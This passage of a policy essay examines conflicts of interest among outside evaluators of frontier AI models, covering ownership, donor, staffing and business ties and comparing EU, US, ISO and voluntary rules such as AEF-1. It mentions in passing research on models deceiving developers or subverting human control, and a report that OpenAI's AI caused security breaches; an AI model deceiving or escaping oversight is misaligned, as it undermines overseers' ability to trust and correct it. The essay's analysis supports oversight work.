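Meta's lack of votes limits what it can order Scale to do, but it still has a claim to almost half of Scale's value. Scale also became more dependent on Meta when Meta's competitors left. OpenAI said soon after the deal that it was winding down its work with Scale. Meta could gain from a high score for its own model or a low one for a competitor's.

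A further risk is that a developer could see an evaluator's private test questions and train its model on them. No evidence shows that Meta has seen Scale's questions, but a similar worry arose over FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised Epoch only verbally not to train on them. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, at about the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI owned no part of Epoch, so a developer can get access to test questions by funding a test, without owning the evaluator.

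### Goodfire's two suitors

Goodfire, a start-up that analyses what happens inside AI models, has links to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four embedded evaluators, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer, while OpenAI staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. The investment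 and the assessment agreement are on the public record, but the evidence for the takeover talks comes from press reports.

The size of Anthropic's stake matters, as does whether Anthropic still holds it. A sale at $5 billion would have brought Anthropic $50 million for every 1 per cent of Goodfire it owned. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. They also do not show what Anthropic can learn as an investor, which OpenAI would presumably want to know before it let Goodfire examine its unreleased models.

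Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might benefit if Goodfire found serious faults in OpenAI's models, but as a Goodfire shareholder it also gains if Goodfire keeps a valuable client happy. Goodfire's other owners have no obvious reason to want OpenAI to look bad, and they may not want to upset a company that has considered paying billions for their shares. The prospect of a sale is therefore probably a stronger pressure on Goodfire than Anthropic's investment, although it gives OpenAI no stake in Goodfire.

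Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks more like contract research than assessment. OpenAI describes its main purpose as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work but welcomes it because OpenAI gets help with a hard problem. If Goodfire later gives an opinion on the finished model, it would be judging a training run it had helped to debug.

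### A shared director and shared investors

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024 and made him chair of its safety and security committee the next month. OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, published that December, included results from Gray Swan's public testing arena. These facts come from OpenAI's documents. As a co-founder, Kolter presumably owns a substantial part of Gray Swan, but the size of his stake is not public.

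Kolter had two reasons to want a good result. As an OpenAI director, he shared responsibility for o1's safety, and as a founder of Gray Swan, he would benefit from OpenAI's continued business. Thousands of outsiders can take part in an arena of this kind, which makes it harder for Gray Swan to arrange a result, but Gray Swan still chooses the rules and decides what counts as a successful attack.

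Venture funds also connect Goodfire to Anthropic. Menlo Ventures led the Goodfire funding round in which Anthropic invested, and Lightspeed Venture Partners took part. A month earlier, Lightspeed had led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic, in which Menlo also invested. Both funds would therefore have had an interest in the result if Goodfire had assessed Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it does not mention investors who own parts of both the evaluator and the developer. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, about having Hugging Face work as an evaluator. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest investors, also invested in Hugging Face in 2023.

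The rules for auditors, credit raters and testing laboratories would treat these ties very differently:

| Tie | SEC rule for auditors | EU rule for credit raters | OSHA's former 2% test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta owns 49% of Scale, which ranks Meta's models | Forbidden, because a client may not own shares in its auditor | Forbidden, because Meta has at least 10% of Scale | OSHA would presume pressure |
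| Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which examines OpenAI's models | No specific ban, because Anthropic is not the client | No ban on a competitor's stake | OSHA would presume pressure if Anthropic held over 2% of Goodfire |
| Kolter joined OpenAI's board and co-founded Gray Swan, which tested OpenAI's model | Forbidden if he owns over 5% of Gray Swan | Disclosure if he owns at least 5%, a ban from 10% | No presumption, because it covers a manufacturer's owners and not its directors |
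| Menlo and Lightspeed invested in both Goodfire and Anthropic, if Goodfire assessed Anthropic | Forbidden if either owns over 5% of Anthropic | Disclosure if one fund owns at least 5% of both, a ban from 10% | OSHA would presume pressure if a major owner of Anthropic held over 2% of Goodfire |

The two financial rules don't cover a stake held by a client's competitor because they are aimed at owners who want the client to do well. OSHA's broader test would suit AI evaluators better, since a few developers compete closely and have the money to invest in the firms that test their competitors.

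### Evaluators that trade with the developer

An evaluator may earn money from a developer even if neither owns a stake in the other. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI, and to sell services based on it to large businesses. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but a damaging report on Claude would make those services harder to sell. The people who assess Claude may have nothing to do with the partnership, which would make the tie similar to the one between a testing group and a client that its sister company advises.

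Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally requests a fair market fee from its clients because it thinks evaluation should become a normal industry. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also removes staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. These rules deal well with ownership, but Apollo still has the usual incentive to please the clients who pay it.

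Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI, examining, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming. That experience makes its staff unusually well qualified, but if OpenAI used methods that Apollo had helped to improve, Apollo would be partly reviewing its own work.

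Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers the cost of computing power and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest. That lets OpenAI keep out a tester who owns shares in a competitor, but OpenAI could also use this power to exclude one it finds too critical.

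An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still come under pressure because it needs the developer to grant access. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping for better access for the second. Nothing suggests it will soften its findings, and it has said it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

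METR also depends on developers. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (free use of their models) for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are these companies' main product and that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. METR cannot pay salaries with tokens, so they are less tempting than cash, but if a developer cut it off, METR would have to buy them or do without.

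Losing access would hurt METR more than losing the tokens. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developers. The other three were of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR can test a public model without its developer's permission, but it needs that permission to examine unreleased models, training records or internal incidents.

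### Staff who have worked for developers, or may

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees. According to Bak-Coleman, METR disclosed that one of its evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. In the same disclosures, METR answered "No" to a standard question about whether any evaluator was working for the company at the time. That answer was accurate, but readers would have learned little from it alone.

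American auditors who seek or receive a job offer from a client must tell their firm and stop working on the audit until the job is no longer a possibility. The temptation to favor a prospective employer may be greater for an AI evaluator, because a job at a frontier developer can come with shares worth far more than a non-profit salary. METR's disclosure lets readers take this into account, but the earlier evidence on disclosure suggests that readers often adjust too little, and taking the evaluator off the work would have been safer.

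Anthropic's own preference is less clear. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market later that month. Faster progress might please investors but would alarm people worried about losing control of AI. A biased evaluator could therefore have overstated or understated the pace, depending on which audience Anthropic cared about more.

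Readers also had little evidence to check the result against. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It disclosed the extent of the redactions, which is some evidence that it was not simply trying to please Anthropic.

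Bak-Coleman gives two examples of evaluators with earlier ties to OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report covering OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI credited him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about mental health. Neither example shows that the evaluator still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Former employees can be harsh critics of the company they left, so a past job is a weaker guide to the direction of bias than a current shareholding.

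Some ties involve people who govern or advise an evaluator. Rajiv Dattani sits on the board of METR, which evaluates Anthropic, and co-founded AIUC, which has an Anthropic co-founder as an investor. METR's profile *Holden Karnofsky* disclosed that Karnofsky, an unpaid adviser, was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gyges reports that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Advisers do not run tests, and it is unclear what role, if any, he still has at METR. But readers would probably trust METR less if they learned of the marriage from a critic rather than from METR.

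Friendships between evaluators and developers are hard to measure. METR has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, in a passage that Gyges quotes. It has also said that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company being audited would have to step aside. An accounting firm could enforce that rule because it has many other people to send, but METR has only about 35 employees, so it would have fewer replacements.

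### Donors who own shares in developers

Donations fund most of METR's work. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street among its main supporters. Anthropic's funding announcements name investors linked to these supporters. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. Jane Street itself invested in Anthropic in 2025.

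The announcements show who invested but not who still holds shares or what the shares are worth now. METR's list names donors without giving amounts, so it doesn't show whether METR depends on any one of them. An employee's donation doesn't come from the firm, and a Jane Street employee who gives to METR may gain very little from the firm's stake in Anthropic.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it would accept money from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation made by or at the direction of a frontier AI company's employee. The stated ban does not cover investors, so an investor with $1 billion in Anthropic shares can apparently still donate, even though an Anthropic engineer with $1 million in shares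 cannot.

The best-known donor tie is less direct and involves Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives large sums to AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation from which METR later separated. Gyges reports that METR has since received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. He suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but says he cannot prove it. If RAND chose METR freely, Coefficient Giving has little power to punish METR for an unwelcome report on Anthropic.

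### Bak-Coleman's network argument

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the ties between AI evaluators and developers form a pattern. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that help create self-described independent evaluators, he argues, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. His map of these links covers the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a charity that funds AI safety, and now runs Guidelight, a member of the forum.

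Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a charity between an investor and an evaluator removes the investor's influence. He asks how people would react if a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell supported the groups that inspected those companies. METR's own test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks the funding structure fails that test, whatever the individuals intend.

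His argument is strongest as a claim about whether evaluators appear independent. The connections he maps cannot show that any finding was wrong, and in a field of a few hundred specialists almost everyone will have worked with almost everyone else. The oil comparison also leaves out the donors' motives. Many of them gave to evaluators because they already feared that AI could be dangerous, whereas oil investors seldom fund inspectors because they fear oil. The donors still aren't impartial, but their motive makes it harder to predict which way their money would bias a report.

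Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. The donor then no longer profits personally, but the charity still has a financial interest in the developer. Suppose a foundation has $8 billion, including $6 billion in one developer's shares, and gives away 5 per cent of its assets each year. If the shares lost half their value, its annual grants would fall from $400 million to $250 million, and the evaluators it supports might lose funding. The foundation could end the tie by selling the shares, which is much easier once the developer is publicly listed.

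METR and Transluce refuse payment from the developers they assess. Most auditors, ship classifiers and credit raters lack this safeguard, and Bak-Coleman's map gives it too little weight. The safeguard is limited, though, because developers can still withhold access.

Evaluators can also point to their published conflict policies. Some of the best evidence against METR comes from its own disclosures, which a body that wanted to hide its ties would not have made. But METR writes its own policy and decides what a reasonable outsider would think. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. An outside review would answer the objection more directly than a longer policy.

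The most practical argument for allowing these ties is that few people can do this work without having worked at a developer or alongside people who do. Barring all of them would leave evaluators who understand the models less well and are easier to mislead, as Boeing misled the FAA. This scarcity is a good reason for METR to hire someone from OpenAI, but a weaker reason to let that person soon help assess OpenAI. An evaluator that examines more than one developer can often keep recent employees off assessments of their former employer, but it cannot avoid conflicts with donors this way because they fund the whole organisation.

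### Political criticism of the funders

Some critics object mainly to what the donors believe. In September, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) urged Congress to investigate what he calls the "Anthropic Network". He claims that a Moskovitz foundation holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that its money supports both METR and journalists who promote fear of AI. He argues that this fear helps Anthropic win favourable regulation, so METR and its funders need it to continue.

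He describes a rise of about fifteenfold, close to the growth in Anthropic's value from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to around a trillion dollars, so his figure for the stake is plausible, though unconfirmed. He also says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and he does not show how much of METR's budget comes from the foundation.

Bass combines a financial conflict with a political one. A donor who owns Anthropic shares may want METR to find Anthropic's models safe enough to sell, which would make METR more lenient towards Anthropic than towards OpenAI. A donor who fears AI may want METR to find any company's models dangerous, which would make it severe with both. METR assesses both companies, so enough comparable reports could eventually help to distinguish the two effects.

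## What must AI evaluators now disclose or avoid?

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act sets the clearest legal limit on who may own an AI certifier, but it does not cover the bodies that test frontier models. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and similar evaluators work mainly under voluntary codes, contracts with developers and their own policies. An evaluator that breaks these rules may lose trust or a contract, but no regulator can fine it over its shareholders the way ESMA fined Fitch and Moody's.

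### What does EU law forbid?

The AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are certifiers that a national authority has approved to check products against EU law. TÜV Rheinland was one when it certified PIP's quality system. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of:

- the provider of the AI system it assesses, which usually means the developer;
- any other operator with an economic interest in that system;
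- the provider's competitors.

The body, its top managers and the staff who carry out assessments may not take part directly in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do work, particularly consultancy, that could conflict with their independent judgement.

The ban on ties to competitors goes further than the American rule for auditors or the European one for credit raters, but Article 31 sets no ownership threshold. If Tern, Calder's fictional rival, owned 1 per cent of a notified body that assessed Calder's agent, the national authority would have to decide whether the body was still independent.

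The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, which leaves out a company that only insures an AI system. Such a company could therefore own the notified body that certifies the system, much as an insurer could own a ship classification society. The body would still have a general duty to protect its impartiality, and the authority could object on that ground.

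Article 31 also covers few certifications. Notified bodies assess AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. They assess some biometric systems too, mainly where the developer has not fully applied the EU's agreed technical standards. Developers check most other high-risk systems themselves, including those that sort job applicants. The article would therefore cover a certifier of diagnostic software built on Claude, but not an evaluator of Claude itself.

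The article has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the first high-risk duties were due to start, so that certifiers could get approval in time. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay those duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Certifiers must already meet the ownership rule to get approval, but few developers need their certificates yet.

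### The EU code for general-purpose models

Article 55, in a different part of the Act, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. It does not require them to hire an outside evaluator, but the EU's code of practice does, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

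Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the duty it covers is legally binding, and following the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce that duty with fines since August 2026, so its view of who counts as independent matters a good deal.

According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. In July 2026 the Commission's AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. The experts suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its response on 21 October and says its views may change.

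A score could be more flexible than a ban, but its effect depends on how the Office combines the parts. Suppose it gave up to ten points each for skill and independence and required 14 in total. An evaluator with ten for skill would pass with only four for independence. A separate minimum for each would prevent this, but it would also disqualify some of the few people who can do the work.

The Office's description also mentions only the provider's influence. An evaluator of OpenAI's models could be free of OpenAI's influence and still belong to an insurer or one of OpenAI's competitors.

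### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not define independence, so a developer could name an evaluator in which it held a minority stake without disclosing the stake. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53.

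Other proposals would give outside verifiers a formal role. California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and an early version would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The bill stalled in committee in 2025. Interest in the idea has since grown. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California wants mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

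Representative Jay Obernolte's office published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. Its first title, on frontier AI, has a part called "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections". A discussion draft invites comments before a bill is introduced and has no legal force.

These proposals make ownership more important, because a certificate with legal force is worth more to a developer. Suppose Calder expects to pay $40 million a year in legal claims, and a certificate would give it a defence against half of them. A pass would then be worth $20 million a year to Calder, plus any extra sales, which would give it more reason to buy into its certifier or shop for a lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly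 designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The same group's overview of American bills, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), still says that outside assessment could reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal reviews.

### The standard for management-system certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It is not a law, and no general law requires developers to get certified. But an accreditation body can suspend a certifier that fails to meet the standard, and many buyers would not accept a certificate from an unaccredited certifier.

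Most of the terms on ownership come from the older standard that it builds on, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in general:

- The certifier must identify the risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, finances and contracts, and show how it eliminates or reduces them.
- It must refuse the work if a relationship poses an unacceptable threat, for instance if its own wholly owned subsidiary asks for a certificate.
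- The certifier, the rest of its legal entity and any company it controls may not sell advice on management systems.
- If a related company has advised the client, the recognised remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying it.

An insurer or an AI developer may therefore own a certifier if the certifier can persuade its accreditation body that the risk is controlled. This has the same weakness as OSHA's revised policy for laboratories, because the certifier is the first to assess its own tie to its owner.

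### AEF-1

AEF-1 is the most detailed code for evaluators of AI models. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, released it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The code is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR used it for its report on frontier risks, and Transluce plans to use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI.

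Its terms on ownership and employment treat the developer and the developer's competitors differently:

| Tie | What AEF-1 requires |
| --- | --- |
| The developer whose system the evaluator tests | It must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator |
| A competitor that owns equity in the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose the stake |
| Staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation | The evaluator must say whether it has any |
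| Other potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | The evaluator must disclose them clearly |

Only the first of these is a ban, and whether it applies depends on control. That would be hard to decide if Scale AI assessed a Meta model under AEF-1. Meta owns 49 per cent of Scale but has no votes in it, so Scale could argue that Meta does not control it. The study of Moody's and Berkshire suggests that an evaluator may favour a large shareholder even if that shareholder has never controlled it.

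Bak-Coleman's second essay, of 3 December 2026, is the most thorough criticism of AEF-1. After he complained about donors and revolving doors in his first essay, people involved in the forum pointed him to the standard, but he thinks it leaves large loopholes.

One gap is that AEF-1's specific question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for a developer. It misses someone who left a developer last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is considering a job offer. Bak-Coleman compares this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under the *PNAS* rule, Tom Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI would have been relevant to the METR report he worked on, because he had left OpenAI less than a year before. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention that job.

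The ban on control also has a gap, because it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse. The evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's shares in it but could still do the assessment. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of the American heart associations, which write guidelines for doctors. Under those rules, a panel member's tie to a company counts if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. The member may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

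That is a useful compromise between disclosure and a ban. Goodfire, for example, could show OpenAI and other evaluators what it found inside a model, while an evaluator without a tie to Anthropic decided whether the model was safe. OpenAI would still benefit from Goodfire's skill, and readers would not have to guess how much to discount a verdict from Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that no disclosure rule can deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. That objection is fair, but it applies to every code on this list, because a developer can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

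The standard's question about employment covers only simultaneous work, but its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts partly fills the gap. METR, for example, disclosed that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, which the question did not require. But a general duty depends on the evaluator noticing its own conflict, which Moore's work on auditors suggests is unreliable. A specific question leaves less to the evaluator's judgement, and adding "or in the past four years" to the one about employment would create almost no extra work.

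Some of his other complaints are weaker. He points out that AEF-1 is far longer than the medical journal editors' one-page policy and that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. Neither makes its rules worse, although the research on conflicts of interest in medicine that it doesn't cite might have helped its authors avoid the gap on recent jobs.

### The open letter and its first test

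The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, is stricter than AEF-1. More than 200 people have signed it, all in a personal capacity. It says evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies:

- should not be "owned or governed by" such companies;
- should have no other significant commercial business with them;
- should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on what they find.

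The letter refers to frontier companies in general, so it would stop OpenAI from owning an evaluator embedded at Anthropic, although AEF-1 allows such ownership. The letter is less clear about smaller stakes. Few people would say that a company with a 5 per cent stake in an evaluator owns it, so Anthropic could argue that its investment in Goodfire is compatible with the letter.

The ownership rule covers companies but not the people who run them. If an OpenAI director personally owned 30 per cent of an evaluator, OpenAI itself would own none of it. The word "governed" might cover a director who also ran the evaluator, but probably not one who only held shares.

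The ban on other business is easier to apply. Accenture trains thousands of its staff to sell services based on Claude, so by the letter's standard it should not be an embedded evaluator at Anthropic. The ban could also apply to AIUC, which earns money from insurance policies that its certificates help to sell. Rajiv Dattani, who co-founded AIUC, signed the letter. AIUC is not breaking the letter's terms, because it certifies agents and is not embedded at a frontier company. But if it became an embedded evaluator at Anthropic and also arranged Anthropic's insurance, it would have other significant business there, and its share of the profit on the policy might also count as a reward that depends on its findings.

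The letter soon faced a practical test. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it, and eight weeks later Transluce announced its pilot at OpenAI. The terms exceed the letter's minimum on money, since Transluce accepts no payment. On access and publication they fall short:

| What the letter asks for | What Transluce got for its pilot |
| --- | --- |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access that Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's |
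| Redactions only for critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property | OpenAI may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Public release of findings after a time-limited process | No publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Unfiltered communication with the board's oversight bodies | Direct access to the safety committee, which also gets the full report |

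Transluce was open about these limits and calls the pilot a first step. If it had refused, the public might have gotten less information than it will now. But Transluce, which chairs the forum, accepted less than the forum had called the minimum, presumably because it could not make OpenAI offer more. A rule against ownership is easier for an evaluator to keep, because it can turn down an investor without the developer's permission.

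### An accord that does not define independence

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. It also calls for an independent board committee to oversee the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

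Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accredited assessors, but her objection is sound. She says, for example, that the objectivity of an evaluator that helped design the controls it reviews "deserves scrutiny". AIUC comes close to this, because it helps developers add filters before it tests them again. Desai still calls AIUC's joint scheme with the AICPA a promising step, without mentioning that Schellman audits for AIUC-1.

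The missing definition already matters. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. If the accord has no test of independence, it provides no way to distinguish an assessment by METR from Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Brundage and colleagues had already proposed some of what the accord leaves out. Their January 2026 paper, which AVERI led, calls for:

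- mandatory disclosure of financial relationships;
- standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop for an auditor with softer ones;
- cooling-off periods for people who move from developers to auditors as well as for those who move the other way;
- urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The cooling-off proposal is stricter than the SEC's rule, which sets no fixed wait for someone who moves from a client to its auditor. A fixed wait would suit AI evaluators better, because a new model often builds on work that a former employee did on the previous one.

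The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Without such a body, the other proposals would rely on auditors to police themselves. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, AIUC and UL Solutions, all of which the body might oversee. These staff know the work well, but they also have an interest in rules that their employers can meet. The paper says that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim.

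### What has OpenAI asked for?

OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors a week before the accord. They include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if attackers could exploit the finding, but it also lets a company present a serious flaw as a problem it has already solved.

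In November OpenAI included conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its protocols for embedded assessors. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI can screen the evaluator's staff for conflicts, but a developer has little reason to object to a tester who hopes to work for it. The SEC's rules instead make the audit firm responsible for its own independence and let a regulator punish the firm.

The protocols also bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

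Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Zico Kolter still chairs that committee and still owns shares in Gray Swan, evaluators will be taking their complaints to a part-owner of another testing company. Kolter's expertise suits him for the job, but the committee could easily avoid the conflict by having another member handle such disputes.

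OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it hopes to help establish best practices. AEF-1 was nearly a year old by then and the open letter was two months old, but OpenAI is right that neither is an industry standard. If the first widely used terms come from contracts that developers draft, they are likely to be strongest on confidentiality, because developers care about it most.

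### How would three ties fare?

Three invented cases show what the rules cover. In the first, one company owns both the insurer Pell and the certifier Northgate, and Pell insures the systems that Northgate certifies. In the second, the developer Tern owns 12 per cent of Northgate, which evaluates Tern's rival, Calder. In the third, Northgate is a charity that gets 40 per cent of its budget from a foundation whose founder has a fortune in Calder shares.

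| Rule | An insurer's parent owns the certifier | A rival developer owns 12% | A main donor holds the developer's shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 (law, notified bodies only) | No specific ban; general duty of impartiality | Probably banned, though the article sets no percentage | No specific ban; general duty of impartiality |
| EU code of practice, as the AI Office describes independence (voluntary) | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless Calder gains influence through the donor |
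| California's SB 53 (law) | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| ISO/IEC 42006 with 17021-1 (standard) | Northgate must control the risk | Northgate must control the risk | Northgate must control the risk |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | General duty to disclose | Specific duty to disclose | No specific question, according to Bak-Coleman |
| Open letter (voluntary) | Probably banned if Northgate is embedded at a frontier company that Pell insures | Unclear, because 12% may not count as being "owned" | General duty to disclose and mitigate |
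| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure, if a donation counts as a financial relationship |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No definition to apply | No definition to apply | No definition to apply |

The effect of the rival's 12 per cent stake depends on what work Northgate is doing. As a notified body certifying Calder's medical software, Northgate would probably have to find a new shareholder. As an evaluator of Calder's frontier model under AEF-1, it could disclose the stake and continue. It could continue even if Tern bought 60 per cent, because AEF-1 bans control only by the developer under test. The law is therefore stricter about a certifier of one medical product than about an evaluator whose verdict might affect every product built on the model.

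The rules overlook the insurer because they were written mostly with developers in mind. Only the letter's terms on other business and contingent rewards come close to a ban, and they cover only embedded evaluators. Readers would also learn little from disclosure of the ownership alone. A hospital would need to know how much of the insured loss Pell keeps, since that determines whether the tie makes Northgate more careful or more lenient. None of these rules specifically calls for that figure.

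Dependence on a donor is the hardest case for the voluntary codes because the codes partly cause it. An evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, must raise money elsewhere, and many of the people willing to fund AI safety work became rich from technology companies or invested early in AI. The open letter calls for funding that would continue after an unwelcome report, but does not say where it should come from. Northgate could meet the letter's three conditions on ownership, business and pay and still lose two-fifths of its budget if its report on Calder angered its donor.

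## Which safeguards suit evaluators of frontier AI?

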